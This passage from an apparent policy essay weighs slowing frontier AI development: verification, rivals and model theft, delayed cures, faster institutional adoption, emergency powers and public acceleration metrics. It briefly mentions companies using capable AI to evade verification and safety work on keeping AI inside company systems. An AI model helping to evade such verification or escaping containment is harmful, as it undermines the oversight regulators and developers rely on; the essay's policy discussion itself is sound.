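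However, such a rule becomes more tempting to break over time. After those 11 doublings, a company that ignored it could complete the next doubling in about three weeks instead of six months. Verification would have to become stricter just as companies gained more capable AI that they might use to evade it.

### Rivals, theft and delayed benefits

A company that slows down alone can delay the most advanced AI only by the length of its lead. If it is six months ahead and halves its pace, a rival at full speed catches up after a year, and the most advanced AI is then six months behind where it would have been. After that, the rival moves ahead and the company's slowdown adds no further delay. The delay could be longer if the rival depends on copying the leader.

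PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's approach. Joe Benton, a former Anthropic safety researcher quoted by Broadband Breakfast, describes colleagues who feel that if their companies stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. But Altman wrote that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, and said in August that OpenAI would act alone until the industry coordinated, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

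China is the hardest case, since American antitrust waivers would have no effect there. Amodei wants to seek an agreement but takes seriously the difficulty of verifying it. Some campaigners want governments to go further. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

Weak security could erase any lead, because a rival could catch up by stealing the best model. A slowdown gives thieves more time, but a company that can't protect its models also gains little by racing, since thieves could take each new one. Pausing at least lets the company repair its defences, though the work OpenAI has described was mainly about keeping AI inside its systems, and keeping thieves out also takes other measures.

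Slowing AI development would also delay cures, and people would die in the meantime. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to around six million more deaths. But even counting only people alive today, lowering the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about eight million lives in expectation, so a delay that achieved this would still be worthwhile. Trump and Huang, who regard such dangers as a hoax or overblown, would presumably reject that trade-off. The delay may also lead to fewer deaths than this estimate suggests, because people could keep using existing models, which most organisations have barely begun to use.

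### Speeding up the institutions

A government that can't slow AI can still try to help institutions adapt faster. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every year and a hospital needs three years to absorb one, so three more arrive before it finishes. Halving either the pace of AI or the hospital's adoption time would reduce that number to one and a half. Halving both would reduce it to three-quarters, so the hospital could finish absorbing one generation before the next arrived.

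Institutions could save time on procurement. A ministry could approve a supplier for a particular use, then rerun its own tests whenever the supplier changed the model, instead of starting a new purchase. A large public body can go from testing to full use within about a year, as happened with the note-taking tool for British probation officers. But that tool makes no decisions, and faster purchasing could also make an institution dependent on AI sooner.

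Trained staff matter more once AI gives advice. The Los Angeles caseworkers' low scores without AI suggest that many lacked the knowledge to recognise wrong advice. They might gain more from training in benefits law than from a course on using chatbots, though the experiment tested neither.

Rules could also change faster. Holden Karnofsky, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), argues that AI risk management could take decades to mature through research alone. He recommends that companies publish rough safety commitments early, then test and keep revising them, much as they develop products. Critics should ask how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. OpenAI's changes since July show that a company can rewrite its safety procedures within weeks. Companies could weaken their rules just as quickly,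 so outsiders would need to see each change and the reasons for it.

Standing emergency powers have the best evidence behind them. South Korea already had a law for approving tests in an emergency when COVID-19 arrived, and officials used it within weeks. An equivalent for AI would let a regulator order a company to stop a training run, with a time limit and court review to prevent abuse. Amodei's June essay proposed something narrower. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026), his proposal would require outside testing of the largest models and let the government block unsafe releases. A company could still use a blocked model to build its successor.

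To know when to use such powers, a regulator also needs regular public figures on how much AI is accelerating research. OpenAI voluntarily published its perplexity score, and Microsoft followed despite the risk of helping competitors. Anthropic has not, and Mowshowitz suspects that securities law makes publication risky for it until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends. A law requiring every leading company to report the same measurements on the same dates would remove that obstacle, and no company would have to reveal its position first.
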